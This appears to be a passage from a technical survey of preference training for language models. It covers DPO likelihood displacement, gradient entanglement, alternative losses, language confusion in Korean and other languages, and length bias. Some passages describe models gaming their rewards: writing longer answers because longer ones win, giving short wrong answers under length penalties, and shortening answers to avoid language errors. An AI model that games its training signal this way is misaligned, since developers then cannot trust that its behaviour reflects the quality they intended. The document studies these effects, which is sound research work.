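Filtering stopped the loss of refusals even though the chosen answers still became much less likely, so the harm depended on which answers gained that probability. Filtering also left far less data to train on, but that can't explain why refusals rose. More likely, they rose because pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low similarity scores, so filtering left a larger share of pairs that compared the two directly. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

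Razin and colleagues also trained each model only on pairs of two refusals, and separately only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusals fell in both cases. If training simply weakened the property the two answers share, the non-refusal pairs should have made the models refuse more. Similarity helps predict how much probability the chosen answers lose, but not which answers gain it. The researchers don't claim that DPO usually has such effects, and they note that developers have used it successfully in many models.

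### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues explain why the probabilities of the two answers tend to move together. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change to the parameters raises each one fastest. A DPO update moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, Yuan and colleagues give the resulting changes as

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l),$$

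$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the pair's current weight. The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large if raising the probability of one answer also raises that of the other. The chosen answer gains probability only if the inner product is below $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected answer loses probability only if it is below $\|g_l\|^2$.

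Suppose the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers have lengths 2 and 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is $2\times3\times0.8=4.8$. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by $(4-4.8)C=-0.8C$ and the rejected answer's by $(4.8-9)C=-4.2C$. The margin grows although both answers become less likely. If the cosine is 0.5, the changes are $+C$ and $-6C$, so the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely, as a developer would want.

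If the chosen answer has the longer gradient, both probabilities can rise instead, which is a problem when the rejected answer is unsafe. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on preferences between summaries, both probabilities rose toward the end of training in Mistral 7B and fell in Llama-3 8B. They report that the rejected answer often has the longer gradient, which makes it more common for both probabilities to fall.

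Similar answers make the entanglement worse because they share words in similar contexts. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer's probability rose. When both answers continued with "sentiment", its probability fell, and when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", it fell further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those for the shared words were closely aligned.

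Each identical word after the point of difference gets an upward push from the chosen answer and a downward push from the rejected one. As in SFT, each push is proportional to 1 minus the word's current probability. If the next word has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", the downward push is twice as strong as the upward one. When the two contexts are similar, each push affects the word in both answers, so the word becomes less likely overall. Two answers in Korean repeat the choice of Korean at every word, so the same reasoning applies. If the model gives Korean a lower probability while writing the rejected answer, the downward push on Korean would be stronger.

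Yuan and colleagues also prove that training on a pair of one-token answers always makes the chosen token more likely, which seems to contradict the "No" and "Never" experiment. But their proof assumes that the hidden state stays fixed and that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over several tokens. Razin and colleagues trained the whole network, so the hidden state could move toward "Yes". Their CHES score has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer, but uses summed hidden states instead of gradients.

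### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland described a related problem, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer concentrates probability on the answer the model already gives the highest probability. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, attribute this effect to the same coupling between gradients.

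The effect follows from how a model converts scores into probabilities. A step of size $\eta$ that makes token $l$ less likely lowers its score by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and raises the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta\pi_i$. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. If four possible next words have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step with $\eta=1$ lowers the score of the last one, the new probabilities are 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The two middle words become less likely although no label marked them as worse. Lowering the score of the 70% word instead gives 60%, 28%, 11% and 1.2%, so all three other words become more likely.

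At the first word where the two answers differ, both have the same preceding text, so the update for the chosen answer cancels the increases of $\eta\pi_i$. After that word, the preceding texts differ, so the update for the chosen answer no longer cancels the increases. The effect should be strongest for off-policy rejected answers, which contain many words to which the model assigns low probability.

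Squeezing can strengthen a shared property as well as weaken it. It makes Korean more likely when the model's most likely next word in a Korean sentence is also Korean, but it can make a switch to English more likely if the model already tends to switch partway through.

### How this fits with the cancellation

Neither displacement nor entanglement contradicts the result that a shared property drops out of the loss. The same approximation gives the effect of one update on any third answer $y'$ with gradient $g'$:

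$$\Delta\log\pi(y')\approx C\,g'\cdot(g_w-g_l).$$

Let $y'$ be an English answer to the King Sejong question. In the log-linear model, $g_w-g_l$ is the feature difference $\Delta\phi$, whose language entry is zero, but $y'$ can still gain probability through its other properties, such as its length. In a neural network, the gradient of $y'$ can also align with $g_w-g_l$ for reasons not found in any list of named properties.

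Training on a pair of Korean answers doesn't directly push the model to change its language, but it doesn't prevent a change either. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty offers some protection, because the model writes new answers during training and the penalty applies to them. DPO on a fixed dataset evaluates only the two answers in each pair, so its loss can stay the same while the model drifts toward English in answers outside the dataset.

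Shared properties don't always drift. When Geng and colleagues trained on pairs in which both answers had three section headings, the average number of headings barely changed. In the refusal experiment, a property that both answers shared in most pairs changed by 26 and 41 percentage points. The two experiments differ in model, data and training settings, so they don't show what makes a shared property stable. A developer who needs a shared property to stay fixed has to measure it after training.

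### Changing the loss

Several methods try to control the two probabilities separately. Chen, Wu and colleagues show that the update for any loss that depends only on the two answers' log-probabilities has the form

$$d_w\,g_w-d_l\,g_l,$$

where $d_w$ is the strength of the push on the chosen answer and $d_l$ that on the rejected one. DPO always makes the two equal. In the log-linear model, if a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are in Korean, a pair of Korean answers pushes the language weight by

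$$(d_w-d_l)(1-p).$$

This is zero for DPO, but a method with unequal pushes changes the weight. Such a method strengthens whatever the answers share if $d_w$ is larger, as a weak SFT term would, and weakens it if $d_l$ is larger.

#### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the right direction for the chosen answer depends on how good it is. A model that writes better answers than those in the data shouldn't learn to produce more of them. They propose two losses, written here with the implied score $s(y)$:

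$$\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(s(y_w))+\sigma(s(y_l)),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{down}}=\sigma(s(y_w))-\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l)).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen answers that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's more, and suits chosen answers that are worse than the model's own.

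At the first step, APO-zero updates the model in the same direction as DPO, so it doesn't prevent entanglement at the start. After that, the upward push on the chosen answer and the downward push on the rejected one each weaken as that answer's score moves away from zero. If the chosen answer's score has reached −0.5 and the rejected answer's −2, the upward push is 2.2 times the downward one, which helps the chosen answer recover. APO-down instead pushes shared properties down. With $\beta=0.1$ and a model that uses Korean 90% of the time, its first update on a pair of Korean answers pushes the language weight by −0.0025.

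D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, that any of 18 checkpoints achieved on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Answers in each pair | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from other models, ranked by a judge | −1.95 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
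| Two from the model itself, ranked by a judge | 0.65 | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| The model's own and a stronger model's revision of it | 0.65 | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| The model's own and a stronger model's separate answer | 2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The results mostly match the theory. APO-down did best when the chosen answers were generally worse than the model's own, and APO-zero did best on the revised answers. In the last row, imitation did better than every comparison-based method. The size of APO-zero's advantage is less certain. On a later version of the benchmark with different questions, its best gain on the revised answers was 5.95 points, against 5.05 for DPO.

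#### Bounded-DPO

The DPO loss can get arbitrarily close to zero if training keeps lowering the rejected answer's probability, even if the chosen answer also becomes less likely. Bounded-DPO limits how much the loss can fall in this way. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replace the model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture,

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

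The reference model is frozen, so the mixture can't fall below its second term. With $\lambda=0.5$, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero improves the loss only as much as doubling the chosen answer's probability. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. At $\lambda=0.5$, its probability can fall by at most half, or 0.69 in log-probability, compared with drops of 48 and 59 in the refusal experiment. The proof doesn't extend to datasets with many pairs, whose updates can interfere with one another.

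Bounded-DPO also reinforces shared properties somewhat. At the first step with $\lambda=0.5$, it pushes the rejected answer down half as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. For the same pair of Korean answers, the language weight gets a push of +0.0025, compared with 0.1 from SFT.

On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 and 72.7, respectively. On school mathematics, the smaller model scored 30.0 with Bounded-DPO and 27.5 with DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

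#### Other penalties

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for departing from the reference model. The usual KL penalty comes from the function $t\log t$, where $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. This function is lowest at $t=0.37$, so it doesn't penalize an answer for losing the first 63% of its probability. The proposed replacement, $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, is lowest at $t=1$, where the probability hasn't changed.

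*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability falls sharply, and adds a term that restrains those tokens. For models that also process images, *ACPO* (2026) describes a loss that keeps the chosen answer's score fairly steady and puts most of the pressure on the rejected answer. In the same experiments, the chosen answer's score under DPO rose briefly and then declined.

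#### Reward calibration

Chen, Wu and colleagues work out how the two pushes should be balanced. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients and is positive, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac1\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. With gradients of lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.9. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both answers became less likely in the earlier example. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the pushes during training to keep the ratio near $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 1.5 in this example. Yuan and colleagues had suggested the same ratio.

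Calibration helped most when ordinary training had gone badly wrong. It raised DPO's average benchmark score on Mistral-7B from 24.3 to 36.4, but models trained with five of the six other losses scored about 36 without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised DPO's score only from 44.8 to 45.3.

Protecting the chosen answer in this way can still weaken a property that both answers share. If the chosen answer has the larger gradient, as it may when it is the longer text, calibration sets $d_w$ below $d_l$. In the log-linear model, a pair of Korean answers would then push the model away from Korean. The band also narrows as the two gradients become more alike, and shrinks to a single point when $\rho$ reaches 1. Reweighting therefore leaves the least room for error on pairs of very similar answers, which are the most prone to displacement.

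## Does preference training teach a model which language to answer in?

Language choice is a convenient test of these views because a program can check which language an answer is in, and the two answers in an ordinary preference pair are usually in the same language. The log-linear model predicts that training on such pairs does not change the choice of language, but that training on pairs whose answers are in different languages does.

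### Measuring language confusion

Language confusion means answering wholly or partly in a language the user did not want. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for it that covers 15 languages. In the monolingual part, users write in their own language and implicitly expect an answer in the same one. In the cross-lingual part, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language, for example with "Reply in Turkish".

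The line-level pass rate is the percentage of answers in which every line is in the right language, according to a language identification program. The word-level pass rate is the percentage of those passing answers that contain no stray words. For Korean and other languages with non-Latin scripts, the word-level test looks for English words from a dictionary. For languages in the Latin script, it looks for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a French answer.

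Suppose a model writes 100 answers to Korean prompts. Ten contain a line in English, and nine of the other 90 contain a stray English word. The line-level rate is 90%, and the word-level rate is also 90% because it covers only the 90 answers without a line in English. That leaves 81 answers with neither error. Either rate can mislead on its own. A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and the other in flawless Arabic has a word-level rate of 100%.

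Post-training can change a model's choice of language completely. The base version of Llama 3 70B passed the line check on 98.8% of Korean prompts, but the instruction-tuned version passed on none. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B passed on all of them. These figures don't separate the effect of preference pairs from that of SFT.

### Ordinary preference data

In another experiment, Marchisio and colleagues separated the two stages. They started from the base version of Cohere's Command R and ran SFT, then preference tuning. One run used only English data. The other included more languages, which made up 10% of the SFT data and 50% of the preference data. The table gives pass rates in percent.

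| Training | Line, monolingual | Line, cross-lingual | Word, monolingual | Word, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| Then English preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |

Imitation affected whether the model answered in the user's language far more than preference tuning did. A small amount of multilingual SFT data brought the monolingual line-level rate to 98.3%, and multilingual preference tuning added only 0.6 points. This is consistent with the algebra, although preference tuning could have added at most 1.7 points.

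The word-level rate fell after preference tuning in all four comparisons, by 2.1 to 5.3 points. The third view could explain this, since same-language pairs do nothing to keep stray words rare. But the experiment can't establish the cause, because it didn't vary only the pairs. If the chosen answers contained more English words than the rejected ones, the model would have learned the fault directly from the pairs. Preference tuning may also have made the answers longer, giving stray words more chances to appear, though the test cut every answer off at 100 tokens.

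Part of the fall could also come from how the word-level rate is defined, since it only counts answers that pass the line check. Preference tuning brought more cross-lingual answers through that check, and these additional answers may have been more likely to contain words in the wrong language. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the share of cross-lingual answers passing both checks rose from about 70% to 78% after multilingual preference tuning. These figures are rough because the two rates don't appear to average over the same languages.

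In 15 answers to Chinese prompts, Marchisio and colleagues found nine points at which Command R switched to English. The model's next-token probabilities were more spread out at those points, leaving an average of 3.6 candidate tokens to sample from, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes sampling more random, lowered the monolingual word-level rate from 97.2% to 86.5%. A modest shift of probability during preference training, such as likelihood displacement, could therefore produce stray words in another language without changing the main language of the answer. The researchers did not test for such a shift.

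A similar pattern appears in the OLMo models. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 32-billion-parameter versions on Korean questions that contained some English words. Characters from unrelated scripts, such as Cyrillic, appeared in 0.2% of the base model's answers, 1.9% after SFT, 7.8% after DPO and 10.3% after further reinforcement learning. Each stage used different data as well as a different loss, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause either.

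### Korean answers against English ones

Pairs that do differ in language give a more direct test. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) built about 10,000 pairs in which the prompt and the chosen answer were in Korean and the rejected answer was in English. They made another set by inserting English or Chinese words at random places in Korean answers. In their main experiment, they trained two small models on the first set with ORPO and compared the results with SFT and DPO.

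They then sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Their measures have almost the same names as those of Marchisio and colleagues but different definitions. The table shows the percentage of OLMo2-7B's answers in which more than 90% of the sentences were at least 90% Korean.

| Temperature | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.0 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
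| 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

DPO clearly changed the model's use of Korean, as the first view predicts for pairs of this kind. But SFT, which used no English answers, did better. Lee and colleagues had proposed that language confusion persists because ordinary training has no penalty for the wrong language. SFT has no such penalty and still matched ORPO, which contains an SFT term, so the results don't show that ORPO's preference term was needed. That term did affect how the models scored text, as ORPO produced the largest difference in loss between clean and language-mixed answers of the methods tested.

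Part of DPO's shortfall may come from the training setup. The researchers list a different optimizer for DPO than for ORPO, and half the batch size, although they describe the conditions as identical.

The pairs suggest another explanation. At a temperature of 1.2, the DPO model's text was still 96% Korean by token, so its remaining errors were mostly foreign words within Korean answers. No pair contained such an answer. A comparison between a Korean and an English answer teaches the model which language to start in. After the first English word, DPO mainly lowers the probability of English following English, which does little to prevent an English word in the middle of a Korean sentence. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of the right Korean token at every position in a Korean answer.

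The Korean answer also won every time, so a model could satisfy all these pairs by always answering in Korean, even when the user writes in English. The tests measured only how much Korean the model produced, so they would not have revealed this.

### Choosing a language from a mixed prompt

Bilingual users often mix languages in a message without saying which one they want the reply in. Oh and colleagues built a benchmark of such prompts in Korean and English. One prompt asks in English why one should do a warm-up set before the main exercise, but "warm-up set" and "exercise" are in Korean. Native speakers judged which language they would expect in reply, and the researchers kept only prompts on which at least two of them agreed. For prompts like this one, the expected language is the one that supplies the grammar, here English.

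Models often answered in the other language. When the grammar was English, OLMo 3.1 answered in English 57% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24%. When explicitly told which language to use, all five models in the study almost always used it, so they could write in either language but misjudged which one the user wanted.

To correct this, Oh and colleagues made 1,079 preference pairs from mixed prompts. The chosen answer was in the language of the prompt's grammar and the rejected answer was in the other language. They sampled both answers from OLMo 3.1 itself. If the model never answered in the right language, they added an instruction naming that language to get an answer, then left the instruction out of the training prompt. One pass of DPO over these pairs takes only about 17 updates. The table gives the percentage of answers in the expected language.

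| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence with Korean words | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| Korean sentence with English words | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| English sentence with Chinese words | 32.5 | 49.1 |
| Chinese sentence with English words | 97.4 | 95.9 |

The training pairs contained only prompts like those in the first two rows. The largest gain came on English sentences with Chinese words, so the training also helped with a language pair it had not covered. Results were mixed on prompts with an instruction and a separate text, where the right language depends on the task. Users usually want an explanation in the language of the instruction, but an edited text should stay in its original language. The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for two of the improvements,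 62.1 for the first row and 48.0 for the fifth.

Unlike a dataset in which Korean always wins, these pairs favor a rule that depends on the prompt over a fixed preference for one language. In the log-linear model, a pair with an English-grammar prompt raises the weight on "amount of English", and a pair with a Korean-grammar prompt lowers it. If there are equally many of each, these changes cancel at the start of training. Every pair, however, raises the weight on a property such as "in the language of the prompt's grammar".

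However, the results don't prove that the model learned this rule. A general shift toward English could also explain the gains on English sentences, and it fits the small drop on Chinese sentences. Answers to Korean sentences did not shift toward English, which counts against this explanation, but the model was so reliable on those prompts that a slight shift might not have shown. There was also no comparison group trained on the same prompts with both answers in the right language.

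### Smaller corrections in Hebrew and Egyptian Arabic

Developers of models for particular languages use similar pairs to fix faults they notice in testing. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2026) describes Hebrew and English models that can call tools such as web search. When a tool returned a long text in a language other than the user's, the model tended to continue in that text's language.

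To make pairs for this case, the developers added a line after the tool's output, either "Make sure your final response is in Hebrew" or the same request for English, and sampled from the model. They then removed the line from the finished pair, so the training prompt contained no explicit request about language and the model had to learn from the pair which language fitted the conversation. These pairs and another set about the model's identity made up a few thousand of 260,000 pairs. For the reasoning versions of the model, a final round of DPO used only these two sets, for 30 updates.

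Shmidman and colleagues don't report how often the model switched to the tool's language before or after this training. Their evaluations cover other abilities, such as translation, summarization and trivia, so the effect of the pairs is unknown. Even with such a measurement, the effect would be hard to isolate, because the SFT data for the reasoning models also included conversations that switch language.

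In *Nile-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) reported that after SFT, their Egyptian Arabic model mixed too much English into its answers, even when the prompt was entirely in Arabic. The model had apparently learned this habit during SFT. They searched the SFT data for answers with the same habit and had the language model Claude rewrite them for use in DPO. The rewritten answers still mixed the languages, but more naturally, so the pairs could teach the model how much English to use and where.

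### Correcting a single word

In many recent models, language confusion mostly consists of stray words in otherwise good answers. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When English words were not counted as errors, 3.3% of the answers contained a word in the wrong language, but such words made up fewer than one in a thousand words overall.

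For DPO and ORPO, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from the model in training, then paired one clean answer with one containing a stray word. They also tested SFT on a public dataset and their own method, token-level policy optimization (TLPO). The table gives the percentage of clean answers and the average accuracy on ten general benchmarks, first with English words allowed and then with every English word counted as an error.

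| Training | Clean, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean, English not allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| SFT | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

With English allowed, DPO roughly halved the share of answers with a stray word but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. ORPO reduced that share by less than a fifth and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Choo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to these methods treating an answer as a unit. The rejected answer may be correct apart from one word, but training lowers the probability of the whole answer. Most of the differences between two separately sampled answers also have nothing to do with language.

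DPO beat ORPO in this experiment, whereas Lee and colleagues found the reverse. The two experiments differ in many ways, one of which is that the rejected answers in this one contained the fault that needed correcting, a stray word in otherwise correct text.

When English was allowed, SFT removed nearly as many stray words as TLPO but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. When English was not allowed, SFT increased the number of stray words. Its accuracy is identical in both settings, which suggests that the researchers tested the same trained models twice. If the example answers contained English words, those models would have learned to use them.

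TLPO starts by having the model write an answer. If the answer contains no language confusion, the method skips it. Otherwise it finds the first token in the wrong language, goes back to the text just before it, and takes the 16 tokens the model considers most likely at that position. It continues each candidate by three more tokens to check whether it leads to a word in the wrong language, and assigns a reward $R(t_i)$ accordingly. Each candidate $t_i$ then gets the advantage

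$$A_i=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(t_i)\,\big(R(t_i)-\mu\big),$$

where $\pi(t_i)$ is the candidate's current probability, $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by those probabilities, and $Z$ makes the absolute values of the advantages add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three candidates, two Korean tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and an English one with 0.3. If the reward is 1 for a Korean token and 0 for an English one, $\mu$ is 0.7, and the advantages are 0.36, 0.14 and −0.5. The Korean tokens' advantages are proportional to their original probabilities, which helps preserve the model's preference between them. The update limits how far each probability can move at once and penalizes departure from the starting model.

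This is still learning from comparison, but the alternatives share all the text before the point of error, so that text cancels out and the comparison is mostly between choices of the next word. As in GRPO, equal rewards give no signal, so the model would learn nothing about which language to answer in from a position where all 16 candidates were in the wrong language.

In a test on 100 prompts, each with three wrong-language tokens among eight candidates, TLPO also lowered the probabilities of wrong-language tokens outside the candidate list. Such side effects did harm in the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, but here they helped.

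On cross-lingual prompts with English not allowed, DPO produced slightly more clean answers than TLPO, 58.3% against 57.3%. Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO with a reward of 1 for a clean answer and −1 for any other. Three of the four models began writing shorter answers, which leave less room for a mistake, and they dropped GRPO from their comparison. The language reward for DeepSeek-R1 was the fraction of words in the target language, which gives a model less reason to shorten its answers.

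### Same-language and mixed-language pairs side by side

None of these experiments compares same-language pairs with mixed-language pairs while keeping everything else equal. *CroCo* comes closest. Its multilingual dataset has answers in seven European languages, and the two answers in a pair can differ in language. Each language appears about as often among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, so the data don't favor any language overall.

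The researchers then varied the language of the prompt. Across the six languages other than Italian, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM's benchmark scores rose by an average of 0.7 points when the prompt matched the language of the chosen answer and fell by 2.2 points when it matched that of the rejected answer. In the second case, any pair with answers in different languages rewards the model for replying in the wrong language. Italian scores instead rose by 7.3 points when the prompt matched the rejected answer, but the Italian average is based on very few datasets.

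*CroCo* also includes training on one language at a time, where both answers in a pair are in the same language. Averaged over all seven languages, this raised scores by 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the multilingual pairs. Without Italian, the gains were 0.2 points for single-language training and 0.7 for the multilingual pairs. The two kinds of training also differ in how many languages the model sees, and the benchmarks measure how well it does a task, not which language it answers in, so the scores can't show whether mixed-language pairs teach language choice.

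A controlled experiment would start from a model that answers Korean prompts in Korean about 80% of the time, so that the share could rise or fall. All versions of the training data would have the same Korean prompts and chosen answers in Korean. The rejected answers would be worse answers in Korean in one version and the same worse answers in English in another. A third model would train on the chosen answers with SFT alone. Each version would also need English prompts, with the languages of the answers reversed, to keep the models from learning to answer every prompt in Korean.

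The versions would have to match as closely as possible in optimizer, number of updates and answer length, and several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would count whole answers in the wrong language separately from stray words, since Lee and colleagues' results suggest that correcting one may not correct the other. They would also track the probabilities of both answers in each pair.

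If the share of Korean stayed near 80% after training on same-language pairs but rose after training on mixed-language pairs, the model would be learning from the difference in language, as in the first view. A rise after SFT but not after training on same-language pairs would support the second view's case for imitation. A consistent change in either direction after training on same-language pairs would support the third view, especially if the chosen answers also became less likely.

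## Should pairs be matched for length and formatting?

Unlike language, length usually differs between the two answers in a preference pair, and the longer answer wins more often than not. Models therefore learn to write longer answers, even though nobody intended it. The same happens with bold text, tables and other formatting. The developer has to decide whether to remove these differences from the pairs, neutralize them or use them.

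### How a small bias became a large one

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) trained reward models on three sets of pairs and then used those models for reinforcement learning. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations. The longer answer won 56% of the pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

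The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, against 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. A simulated judge preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, nearly as often as with the learned reward (58%). The judge's bias toward long answers can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time.

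DPO has the same problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that chosen answers in HH-RLHF averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO training on these differences of 5% and 8%, models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Similarly, in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, a preference for three headings over two produced 81 headings. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that biased labels are only part of the cause and that the DPO algorithm itself relies on length.

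### Length bias in 2025 and 2026

Length bias has persisted despite several years of proposed remedies. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still described reward models as usually favoring longer answers regardless of quality. A habit of writing too much also doesn't give a model control over length. *LIFEBench*, a 2025 benchmark of explicit length instructions, found that models asked for very long texts, such as a 10,000-word novel, often stopped far too early or refused.

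Reinforcement learning for reasoning has a similar problem with length, and a common remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that such penalties lowered task performance at every strength tested, whereas multiplying the reward by a length factor did not. This may be because of groups in which every sampled answer is wrong and earns zero. Subtracting a penalty gives the shortest answer in such a group the highest reward, so the model learns to give short wrong answers. Multiplying by a length factor leaves every reward in the group at zero.

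Removing the influence of length altogether can also go too far. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier remedies had made reward models less accurate because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. A developer therefore needs to know what each remedy teaches the reward model about length, as well as whether it removes the bias.

### Keeping only pairs of similar length

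The simplest remedy is to discard pairs whose answers differ too much in length. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) did this for two Japanese models. They sampled four answers to each prompt from the model in training, had another model score them, and paired the best with the worst. They dropped every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger one.

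The filter would discard the pair about King Sejong, because Answer A has three sentences and Answer B has one. It would keep a pair whose answers have 300 and 200 tokens, and if the longer answer won most such pairs, length would still predict the label. Suppose the longer answer wins four times out of five. In the log-linear model with length as the only property, the weight per token that fits these labels is $\ln 4/(100\beta)$, or $0.014/\beta$, when the answers differ by 100 tokens, and $0.028/\beta$ when they differ by 50. Halving the difference halves the first update but doubles the final weight. A cap on the difference therefore slows the learning of a length bias but does not necessarily reduce the final bias.

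LLM-jp-4 is also a reasoning model, and the filter compares only the final answers. The developers told the judge to ignore the length of the reasoning, but the DPO loss covers the reasoning too. If better answers tended to follow longer reasoning, the model could still learn to reason longer. The developers' published evaluations compare finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of the filter.

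Matching pairs exactly for length would make length a shared property. That would remove the length bias, but the pairs would then teach nothing about how long an answer should be, so they wouldn't correct a model that already writes too much.

### Balancing which answer is longer

A developer can instead leave the lengths alone and balance the pairs so that the longer answer wins half the time. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won half the time in each group. The table shows the effect on their reward models. The correlation is between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

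| Dataset | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, balanced | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets, but accuracy fell on all three. Some of that drop may come from having fewer training pairs. Some may also come from the test, where the longer answer usually wins, so a reward model that favors long answers has an advantage.

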